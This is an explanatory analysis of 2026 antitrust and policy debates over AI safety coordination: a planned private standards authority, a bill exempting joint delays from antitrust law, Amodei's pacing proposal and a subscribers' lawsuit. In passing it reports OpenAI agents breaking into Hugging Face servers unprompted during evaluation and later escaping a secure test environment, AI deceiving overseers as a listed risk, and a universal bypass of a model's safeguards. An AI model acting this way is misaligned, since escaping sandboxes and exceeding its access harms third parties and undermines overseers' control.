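*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. The Chinese financial journalist 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both accounts may be right, since the two executives' opposition could have reduced officials' support for the order. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic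 to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began discussing the body before September 12, when Amodei publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

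That confirmation covers only the project's existence and its origin. Most of what else has come out rests on unnamed people who spoke to The Information for a story published on September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. According to that story and the accounts based on it:

- The companies tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.
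- They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.
- It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for auditors.
- The working group was discussing possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. It had not yet contacted everyone on its list.

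The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but several people in the group thought the center lacked the resources to keep up. The group had also not decided who could join the authority, and nobody had set out what would happen to a member that broke its rules. The authority's reported functions do not include coordinating a slowdown, although Hassabis's original proposal did.

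By early December the companies had apparently neither launched the authority nor published a charter. Their target period extended into 2027, so they were not yet late.

### What changes without federal oversight

Hassabis's plan would have protected developers well from antitrust liability only in its second stage. Once a statute required models to pass the tests, a developer that held back a failed model would be obeying the law. A regulator with power over releases might also give developers implied immunity from antitrust suits, as the SEC's powers did for the investment banks in *Credit Suisse*.

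While the tests were voluntary, developers would have had neither protection. The executive order would probably not have provided either, because courts infer antitrust immunity from Congress's intent and a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act. At first, a federally supervised body would therefore have exposed its members to only somewhat less antitrust risk than a private one. The difference would have grown if Congress had later made the tests compulsory.

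Supervision would still have been useful in a lawsuit, because officials could have confirmed that a danger was real and kept developers from discussing prices and launch dates at safety meetings. A private authority has to rely on its own minutes and experts, which a judge has less reason to trust.

Lobbying would also be riskier for the developers. Companies are allowed to lobby the government jointly for a rule, but after *Allied Tube* they could be liable for voting for the same rule on a private committee. They also could not rely on the White House's suggestion as a defense. The Justice Department sued the carmakers over joint work the government had encouraged, and the European Commission fined the French farmers' federations for a deal a minister had pressed them to make.

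The 2004 law on standards bodies would not help much, because it leaves member companies exposed to treble damages and probably would not protect an authority in which only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had votes.

The companies can ask for the government's view before they start. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey thought a business review letter would suit the problem well, but wished for more confidence in today's antitrust agencies. The Justice Department took an average of 127 days to answer requests for these letters in the 2010s. At that pace, it would answer a request sent on September 24 around January 29, 2027, close to the planned launch. The companies may already have sent a request without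 the public knowing, because the department does not publish requests until it answers them.

### Which rules a private body could adopt

Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar, published his analysis of private AI standards on September 15, before the details of the authority came out. He prefers a private or mixed body to legislation, which he considers too slow and too exposed to interest groups. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, thinks existing law, the courts and the FTC can deal with dangerous AI products. Hovenkamp replies that this enforcement comes after the harm, and that industries would hardly need so many bodies to set safety rules in advance if it worked well enough. About 600 private standards bodies operate in the United States. The Supreme Court first approved standard-setting by competitors in 1925, in a case about maple flooring.

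A plaintiff who challenges a standard must prove market power and show that the standard actually limits competition on price or quality. The authority would probably have market power, so its legal risk would depend mostly on how far each rule limited what developers could sell. The table applies that reasoning to four powers the authority might want.

| Power | Legal risk for a private body | What would reduce the risk |
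|---|---|---|
| Publishing a test | Low, because each developer decides what to do about its result | Letting outsiders help write the test |
| Certifying a model | Moderate, because a developer without a certificate may lose customers | The same test for everyone, independent examiners and an appeal |
| Penalising a member | Depends on the rule that the penalty enforces | Notice, a hearing and a penalty in proportion to the offence |
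| Ordering a delay | High, because the order restricts output | An order from a public authority instead |

If the authority publishes a method for measuring how well a model can break into software, a developer whose model scores badly can still sell it, and each customer can decide whether the score matters. Hovenkamp's worry that rivals will restrict output for profit hardly applies here, because no developer has agreed to sell less.

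Certification has more effect if hospitals and banks refuse to buy uncertified models. Even then, a developer that failed a reasonable and fairly run test would find it hard to win in court. The authority would be easiest to challenge if a competitor's employees ran the tests. Those employees would also receive models up to 30 days before release and learn a good deal from them, including when each developer plans to launch. If they told their employers, rivals could exchange release dates through the testing programme.

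A standards body can't enforce its rules as a government does, but Hovenkamp thinks its members may agree not to deploy a product that the body has identified as unsafe. Fining a member for releasing a model that had failed the hacking test would enforce that kind of rule, but fining it for releasing any model before June would enforce an output restriction, even if the member received a fair hearing.

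Private penalties are also weak, because a developer that dislikes its fine can leave the authority more easily than a broker can leave FINRA. The authority could put much more pressure on a developer if the members that rent out computing power agreed to stop supplying that developer, but that would be a joint refusal to deal with a competitor. Insurers might offer a safer form of pressure. Hovenkamp points out that they often belong to standards bodies and sometimes refuse to insure products that fall short. An insurer can make this decision alone, without an agreement between developers.

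Hovenkamp's argument does not support the slowdown that Hassabis described. A rule against deploying unsafe products applies to finished models that somebody has tested, but a slowdown in development would also apply to models that do not exist yet, which nobody could have found unsafe. If two developers' models fail the hacking test and a third developer's model passes, the safety rule lets the third developer sell its model. A general slowdown would hold that model back too, which would benefit the two developers whose models failed.

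The authority could still warn the public and the government that several models had failed, and recommend that developers wait. Each developer would then have to decide for itself whether to do so. If developers first used the authority's meetings to assure one another that they would all follow the recommendation, a court could find that they had made an agreement.

### Board seats and money

Hassabis wanted a majority of independent board members, and FINRA also requires its public governors to outnumber those from the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that an independent majority may not be enough, because public members' conflicts of interest can gradually change a board's priorities. It also points out that most people who can properly test frontier models now work in the private sector.

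The reported candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His experience would be valuable to the authority, but a developer whose model had failed a test could reasonably object to an adviser with a role at a competitor's foundation. Barring such advisers from decisions on individual test results would be more practical than excluding everyone who has worked with a developer.

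Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, is more worried about independence from the president. By his account, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. He proposes an independent board based on the one that writes international accounting standards. Members of the accounting board work full time, give up their ties to accounting firms and draw salaries from a foundation they do not control. Since 2009, securities regulators have been able to veto appointments to that board but nothing else.

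That board's history is a warning to the three developers. Accountants' own associations set up its predecessor in 1973, and for a quarter of a century it was, in Gadinis's words, "a club". The present, independent board replaced it in 2001 because the SEC would not otherwise recognise the rules. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards. A private AI authority with no regulator to satisfy would lack the pressure that made the accountants reform.

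Industry funding is a separate problem. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares developers that pay for their own evaluation with the companies that paid agencies to rate their debt before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends separating three jobs from the start: defining what counts as safe, building testing equipment, and running evaluations. Funding for the definitions would come only from outside the industry, while developers could pay for shared testing equipment through an engineering body such as MLCommons.

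This division would make independence cheaper. Suppose writing the definitions costs $10 million a year and the testing equipment costs $200 million. Governments and charities would have to provide only the $10 million, and developers could pay for the equipment without influencing the pass mark. Hassabis justifies industry funding by the cost of expert salaries and computing power, and testing accounts for most of the computing cost. Salaries are harder to separate, because the people who write good definitions could also earn a great deal at a frontier developer.

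### Open-weight developers, appeals and enforcement

Open-weight developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Hassabis would have the standards body cover these models and give open-source representatives seats on its board. The reported plan is narrower. According to 李, the group did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta and many open-source developers, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

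Developers left out at first would avoid the cost of testing, but other companies could write the rules before they joined. This matters most for rules that suit closed models. Hassabis wanted developers to work with the body on critical flaws found after release. A company that runs its model on its own computers can repair it, but an open-weight developer cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. A requirement to repair every copy would therefore exclude open-weight models. The authority could defend a stricter test for open-weight models because mistakes are harder to undo, but it would need evidence about the danger of the particular model.

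Some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who writes them. His complaint applies more to the three-company working group than to Hassabis's original proposal. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, call private standards the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI, but they mean voluntary standards that many kinds of participant develop through an open process. The working group does not meet that description, because its three companies draft the rules first and invite others later.

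Neither Hassabis's essay nor 李's account describes an appeals process. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC, so the loss of federal oversight also removes this route of appeal. The authority could partly replace it with a panel of outside arbitrators who have the power to order a new test. The panel would have to work fast, because a developer that wins its appeal after six months may already have lost its customers.

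Outside testing does not require a new authority. Gadinis notes that METR spent a month in spring 2026 with unreleased models from four developers, and that Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal way around its safeguards and published the result. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and has begun registering auditors. In his view, these auditors still lack a written standard to check developers against. The authority could supply one without the power to punish.

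Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Stan also lists Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among the critics of self-regulation. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, without solving the problem. The authority's reported functions overlap with the Forum's work, so it is reasonable to suspect the same here. The authority would add most if it disclosed when its own founders failed tests.

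Even then, foreign governments may not accept the body's verdicts. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards. On September 22, two days before The Information's story, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI.

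## The bill to protect cooperation on AI security risks, July 2026 onward

On July 23, 2026, two senators and two representatives introduced a bill that would let rival AI developers share security information and agree to delay their models without breaking antitrust law. Developers would have to notify the Justice Department before a delay but would not need its permission. Congress had apparently not passed the bill by early December.

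The sponsors were Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, a Democrat and a Republican from each chamber. They presented the bill mainly as a defence against China. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) lists espionage by "Communist China" first among the threats. A one-page summary, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), concentrates on distillation. Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to pass as ordinary customers.

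The summary's list of what companies could do includes sharing information and assistance but not delaying models. Yet protecting delays would change the law much more than protecting sharing, because companies can already lawfully share a good deal of technical information.

### The six covered risks

Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), the exemption applies only to a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". This means the potential for any of the following:

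1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organisation that one of them controls, steals, distils, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, or takes it out of its operators' control, with a significant effect on security, public health or safety.
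4. AI substantially weakens people's ability to oversee, contain or shut it down, for instance by deceiving them.
5. AI improves its own abilities, or those of other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the first four outcomes.
6. Somebody gains unauthorised access to AI that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes, or does so for one of the four countries.

Only the first risk always involves a foreign adversary. The three developers' hacking capability would fit the second risk, and probably the third, even if the most likely attackers were American criminals.

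The list leaves out false statements by chatbots, biased hiring software and many other ordinary harms. It is much narrower than the Competitive Enterprise Institute's proposed safe harbour, which would cover joint work on hallucinations. But the word "potential" sets no minimum probability. Any model that programs well has some potential to help write an offensive cyber weapon, so developers could describe a lot of product planning as work on a covered risk. A court would have to rely on the word "substantially" to limit the definition.

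### Sharing, helping and delaying

The bill first protects companies that exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another a testing tool or an engineer who understands a particular flaw. Nobody has to file anything, so an engineer who finds a flaw could warn a rival the same day.

A second provision would let companies "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce covered risks by delaying or limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. It would cover both the three-month delay and the wider pause that Alaga and Schuett designed, in which developers also stop training. Limiting tests can reduce risk because tests can themselves be dangerous. Just Security mentions a recent incident in which an OpenAI model hacked into the servers of Hugging Face,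 a platform for sharing models, during an evaluation.

Companies may not use the first provision for price fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The sponsors' summary lists most of these practices as things that "stay illegal", but the bill applies the list only to information and assistance, not to delays and limits.

The gap could matter to a company that the developers suspect of distilling their models. If all three agree to close its accounts, the first provision does not protect them, because they are boycotting a customer. They could instead describe the agreement as a limit on the "use" of their models, notify the Justice Department and rely on the second provision. The text does not rule out that reading, though a judge might reject it.

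### What the companies would have to prove

A subscriber could still sue over a delay. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so each developer that relied on it would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with a covered risk, although an "insubstantial part" of an action may serve other purposes.

Suppose again that a three-month delay costs a million subscribers ten dollars each. The developers owe nothing if a court thinks it 55 percent likely that their purpose was security, but they could owe $30 million in treble damages if it thinks this only 45 percent likely. The bill has no intermediate outcome like the single damages that a registered joint venture pays.

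Purpose will be difficult to prove because a delay nearly always helps somebody commercially. For example, one of the three developers might be two months behind, and its chief executive might write to a colleague that the pause will let the company catch up. The message wouldn't establish that catching up was a substantial purpose of the delay, but a plaintiff would use it as key evidence. Developers could reduce this risk by having their safety staff decide on the delay before anyone in sales learns of it.

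A company that receives information or assistance must also use it for security and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. For example, it could confine a rival's test results to a separate safety team. A recipient without such controls would lose the exemption, though the sender apparently would not.

Even a strong defence costs money to present. A registered joint venture can recover its legal costs from someone who brings a frivolous suit, but the bill would not give developers that right.

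### Notice to the Justice Department

Before a delay begins, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice specifying the covered risk and the scope of the restriction. The department does not have to reply, and the companies could start the delay the same day they send the notice.

Notice is therefore not approval. Even if the department does nothing at first, it can still sue later, and so can customers. A full and prompt notice would help the companies show good faith, but it would also be proof of their agreement.

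The department would have to keep the notice from the public and could use it only to seek an injunction. This avoids the publicity of a business review letter. But subscribers might never learn that the developers had agreed to wait, and a fourth developer could not object to an arrangement it did not know about. By contrast, each registered joint venture is announced in the Federal Register.

The bill requires advance notice only for delays and other limits on AI, although the sponsors' summary mentions notice before "any coordinated action".

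### When a court could stop a delay

The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction against conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not protect the developers from an injunction if they failed to prove good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the attorney general showed that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall.

An honest delay could weaken security. The models that find software flaws may also be the best tools for repairing them, so holding the models back could slow repairs. If a foreign laboratory then released an equally capable model in the fifth week, attackers would have that capability and many defenders would not. A court could then end the delay on this ground. The developers would not owe damages for the weeks they had already waited, because the ground removes only their protection against an injunction.

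That is a sensible way to treat an honest mistake. However, the attorney general would have to compare what happens with the delay to what would happen without it. The Antitrust Division has few people who could do this, and the bill does not require the department to consult anyone else who can.

### Who decides, and for how long

The developers would decide first whether a covered risk existed. A court might review their decision, possibly years later, but no official would have to confirm the danger before the delay began. It is also unclear what would happen if the developers were sincere but wrong. They would have to prove their purpose and good faith, but the bill does not clearly require them to prove that the model could do what they feared. Judges would probably treat careful test results as evidence of sincerity and be suspicious if there were none.

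The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and does not require the developers to review it. The exclusive-purpose test sets a rough limit. If software makers finish their repairs after five weeks, the developers could hardly claim that waiting another eight weeks serves only to reduce the risk. But a plaintiff would have to know that the repairs were finished, and the developers would not have to report this to the Justice Department.

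The bill also doesn't require developers to choose the mildest restriction that would work. They could hold back whole models when switching off the hacking capability would have been enough, as long as their purpose was genuine. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act and European law are stricter on this point.

The exemption would cover federal and many state antitrust claims. The bill borrows its definition of antitrust law from the 2015 cybersecurity act, which includes state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal statutes. The bill adds that state laws are consistent to the extent they do not conflict with those statutes. A state with a stricter law might argue that its law conflicts and so falls outside the exemption. Customers could still sue for breach of contract, since the bill lacks the defence that section 708 gives to suppliers who miss a delivery during an emergency.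 The exemption would not affect claims under European or British law.

The bill gives no standards body or technical agency a formal role, and the FTC doesn't receive the notices. A separate bill shows that Congress could give technical experts some of the work. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported in October that members of both parties wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal technical agency, to help counter distillation by foreign companies.

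Developers could still choose to involve a standards body. The exemption covers "non-Federal entities", a term broad enough to include an auditor or a private authority as well as the developers. That would fill a gap in the 2004 law on standards bodies, which does not protect their members. It would also make the shared auditor that Felstead examined much safer legally. An independent laboratory's finding would not decide the case, but it would be better evidence of a real danger than the developers' own tests.

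### Arguments over the design

The fullest public defence of the bill is the article in Just Security, written by people who helped develop the proposal through the Law Reform Institute. The bill's sponsors list the institute as a supporter, along with Google, which would be one of the most likely users of the exemption.

The best argument from the bill's supporters is that it would speed up cooperation. They quote a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would block most contact between ordinary employees of rival companies unless there was official guidance or a safe harbour. A statute would let those lawyers approve a type of contact in advance instead of analysing each one. It would also help start-ups, which have less money for legal advice and no place in the Frontier Model Forum.

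The article also describes a delay that would be less suspect than a pause the companies ran by themselves. A recent executive order asked developers to let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release, and earlier reports had suggested 90. Three developers might be willing to give officials 90 days, but each might fear losing customers if it alone waited the extra 60. Under the bill, they could agree to wait together. Government testers would have the models during the delay, so someone other than the developers could check whether the time was useful.

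Just Security concludes that the safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". This is convincing for information sharing, where the bill bans the most obvious abuses and the companies keep competing. It is much less convincing for delays, because the main safeguards against an unjustified delay are a secret notice that nobody has to answer and a lawsuit that customers may not know they can bring.

Supporters could reply that prior approval takes too long, since the average business review in the 2010s took longer than the three-month delay would. This is a good reason to let a delay start without approval, but not a reason to omit an end date or a technical expert's review after the delay begins.

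Some opponents dislike the whole idea of an exemption. On September 15, two Senate Republicans criticised antitrust exemptions for AI companies, according to *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026). They were responding to the wider debate about a slowdown rather than to the details of this bill.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

On July 13, ten days before they introduced the Act, Schiff and Banks tried a faster route by filing a similar exemption as an amendment to the Senate's defence policy bill for 2027. Congress passes a defence policy bill nearly every year, so members often attach unrelated proposals to it. The Congressional Record, the official record of proceedings in Congress, prints the amendment's text.

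The amendment and the Act are clearly versions of one proposal. The amendment refers to companies "described in section 3" but has no section 3, so the senators' staff probably adapted it from a draft of a separate bill. The two versions list nearly the same six risks but differ on delays and on the attorney general's power.

| Issue | Amendment of July 13 | Act of July 23 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies may do about a delay | Exchange information and assistance to coordinate strategies for it | Coordinate or agree on the delay itself |
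| Who receives the notice | The attorney general | The head of the Antitrust Division |
| Who can remove the protection for bad faith | The attorney general, by a determination | A court, if the companies fail to prove their defence |
| A delay that increases the risk | No specific provision | The attorney general can seek an injunction |

The amendment would have given the government more control. If the attorney general determined that companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition, they would lose the exemption, and customers could sue them for treble damages. That would have been a real check on self-serving delays, but it would also have let an attorney general threaten developers out of favour with the White House. The Act leaves the decision to judges. Its wording on delays is also safer for the companies, because the amendment arguably protected their discussions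 but not the agreement they reached.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defence bill earlier in the year. Pictures of Schiff and Banks accompany the story, so the exemption was probably theirs. The headline describes it only as "sought", which suggests that the deal did not last.

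In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the defence bill that the full House had passed with a version from the Senate Armed Services Committee, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own. On December 8 the two chambers failed to agree on a compromise and put forward competing bills, according to *Competing defense bills emerge* (Cole, 2026). That article covers the renaming of the Defense Department and does not mention AI.

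The separate Act had made little visible progress. The U.S. House's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) had nine sponsors, six Republicans and three Democrats, and went to the Judiciary Committee on the day they introduced it. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), showed no further action by late August, and there was apparently none by early December. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the Act if it has not passed by then.

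## The request for an antitrust waiver and the lawsuit, September to December 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down together and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so they could discuss a slowdown. Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had already made an illegal agreement by answering one another in public. The Trump administration rejected the idea of an exemption, and by early December the court had apparently not ruled on the lawsuit.

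### Warnings over the summer

In June, Anthropic published research reporting that its Claude models already wrote most of the new code in its codebase. If AI does more of the work of building AI, each generation of models may arrive faster than the last, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic argued that the world had no tools for deliberately slowing this process.

The next month, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford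 of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party.

### What Amodei would do alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for going further in September. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July without being asked to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

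Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they had. He did not propose to stop training. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic committed on its own to the first step of his plan. It would give a team of outside evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. The evaluators would examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. This needed no waiver, because a company can let inspectors in without consulting its rivals.

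Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that such evaluators would stay independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them. Evaluators who earned a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earned would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Their testimony that a delay was necessary could also carry less weight with a judge if they hoped to work for the company that wanted the delay.

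### What Amodei wanted permission for

In the second step, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this was legally difficult. He wanted the US government to mediate the talks, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, would be handled by diplomats.

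A waiver for conversations would not necessarily protect an agreement that came out of them. Three developers could use it to compare evidence that their models can hack widely used software, and even to discuss whether to delay releasing them. But if they then promised one another to hold the models back for three months, the waiver might not cover that promise. The senators' failed amendment to the defence bill had a similar weakness.

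The administration also could not have given the developers full protection by itself, since only a statute could stop subscribers from suing.

### Replies from rivals and from Washington

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He promised to give evaluators the same access and said pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI in recent weeks, as Constantin reported. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote only, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly.

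Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework for safety but did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The three companies were planning their private standards body at the time.

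Within days, President Trump used social media to reject the calls for regulation and describe efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". Some people close to the president had opposed Amodei's ideas before the essay. In August, David Sacks, who became Trump's AI adviser in 2025, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

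On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord overlapped with the first step of Amodei's plan, but the instruction to press ahead was the opposite of the second step.

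In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means building a barrier that keeps competitors out. A broad exemption goes much further than the waiver Amodei had described, so either the companies were now asking for more or the two sides were describing the same request differently.

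### The subscribers' lawsuit

The four plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* filed their complaint on September 18 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent every paid US subscriber to those services. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California.

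The plaintiffs allege that the four developers made a horizontal agreement to improve their competing products more slowly, in violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. They say this makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Huamani's quotation from the complaint. They do not object if the companies ask Congress for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares some of Amodei's fears and said AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

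According to Stan, the complaint does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. That is probably sensible, because the plaintiffs would gain little by attacking the companies' sincerity. A sincere belief that competition is dangerous has not been a defence since the National Society of Professional Engineers lost its case in 1978.

The four companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment. Existing law gives them several possible answers to each part of the claim.

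### Whether the companies agreed

The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan reports that the complaint relies entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. A judge will dismiss the complaint unless the facts it alleges plausibly suggest an agreement, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that alleging parallel conduct alone is not enough.

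| Company | Public statements | Specific commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei proposed common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Outside evaluators, whatever its rivals did |
| OpenAI | Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Lehane confirmed joint work | The same access for evaluators |
| Google | Hassabis agreed, and Lehane named Google DeepMind as a partner | Joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic |
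| SpaceXAI | Musk wrote that Amodei was right | None |

OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is the clearest commitment, but it does not oblige either company to slow down. Companies routinely match one another's warranties and discounts without an agreement. The replies about speed show that the executives held the same opinion. None of the quoted replies contains a date, a rate or a limit, and it is hard to prove that companies committed to a scheme that has no terms. The case against SpaceXAI is especially weak because Lehane did not name it as a partner and Musk's reply was three words long.

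The July statement is better evidence for the plaintiffs. Its signatories wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If slowing down makes sense for a company only when its rivals do the same, a slowdown suggests that they agreed to it. Slowing down alone would have been especially damaging in September, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both racing to list on the stock market, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), although OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026. But this argument works only if the companies did slow down.

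The timing of the joint work may matter more. In the weeks when pacing was a main topic inside OpenAI, the company was also meeting Anthropic and Google about standards. A plaintiff would certainly ask whether the executives kept the two subjects apart. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' messages and notes from those weeks. Those records could show that the companies agreed on pace, or that they discussed only tests and auditors.

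The complaint also presents the request for a waiver as evidence of guilt. It argues, under the heading "consciousness of antitrust risk", that Amodei's request proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait proves they intended to. This is one of its weaker arguments, because careful companies ask about the law even before doing something lawful, and Altman may have meant that OpenAI would begin with steps that needed no exemption. If courts treated such questions as admissions, companies would stop asking them in public.

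The defendants could also point to independent reasons for slowing down. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment, which is a good reason for a developer to pause whether or not its rivals do.

On the public record alone, the plaintiffs can show that Amodei invited rivals to negotiate an agreement, but they have much less evidence that the rivals made one. The FTC can challenge an invitation to collude under the FTC Act, even if nobody accepts it. Subscribers cannot sue under that act, so they must prove an actual agreement.

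### Whether slower progress is an output restriction

The plaintiffs argue that an agreement to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers. If the developers did agree on a speed, the agreement would fit the description of an output restriction, because it would delay their products. The European Commission took a similar view of the carmakers that agreed to limit the size of their AdBlue tanks, although they had not agreed to sell fewer cars. An American judge might hesitate to apply the per se rule, because courts normally reserve it for types of agreement they know well, and they have never ruled on an agreement about the pace of AI research.

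The result could depend on what "unchecked" means in Amodei's phrase about limiting the rate of unchecked progress. Suppose the developers agree that nobody may begin training a much larger model until evaluators have finished a six-week review of the last one. A developer with good safeguards can pass the review and continue at its own speed, so the rule works much like a safety standard. If they agree that nobody may train a larger model more than once a year, a developer that passes every review still has to wait. That agreement restricts output even if the companies have good reasons for it.

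One sentence in Amodei's essay could help the plaintiffs under either test. In it, he argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Normally, a company that stops to make its product safer risks losing customers to a rival that carries on. An agreement removes that risk for everyone who joins, and the plaintiffs argue that the companies should have to bear it.

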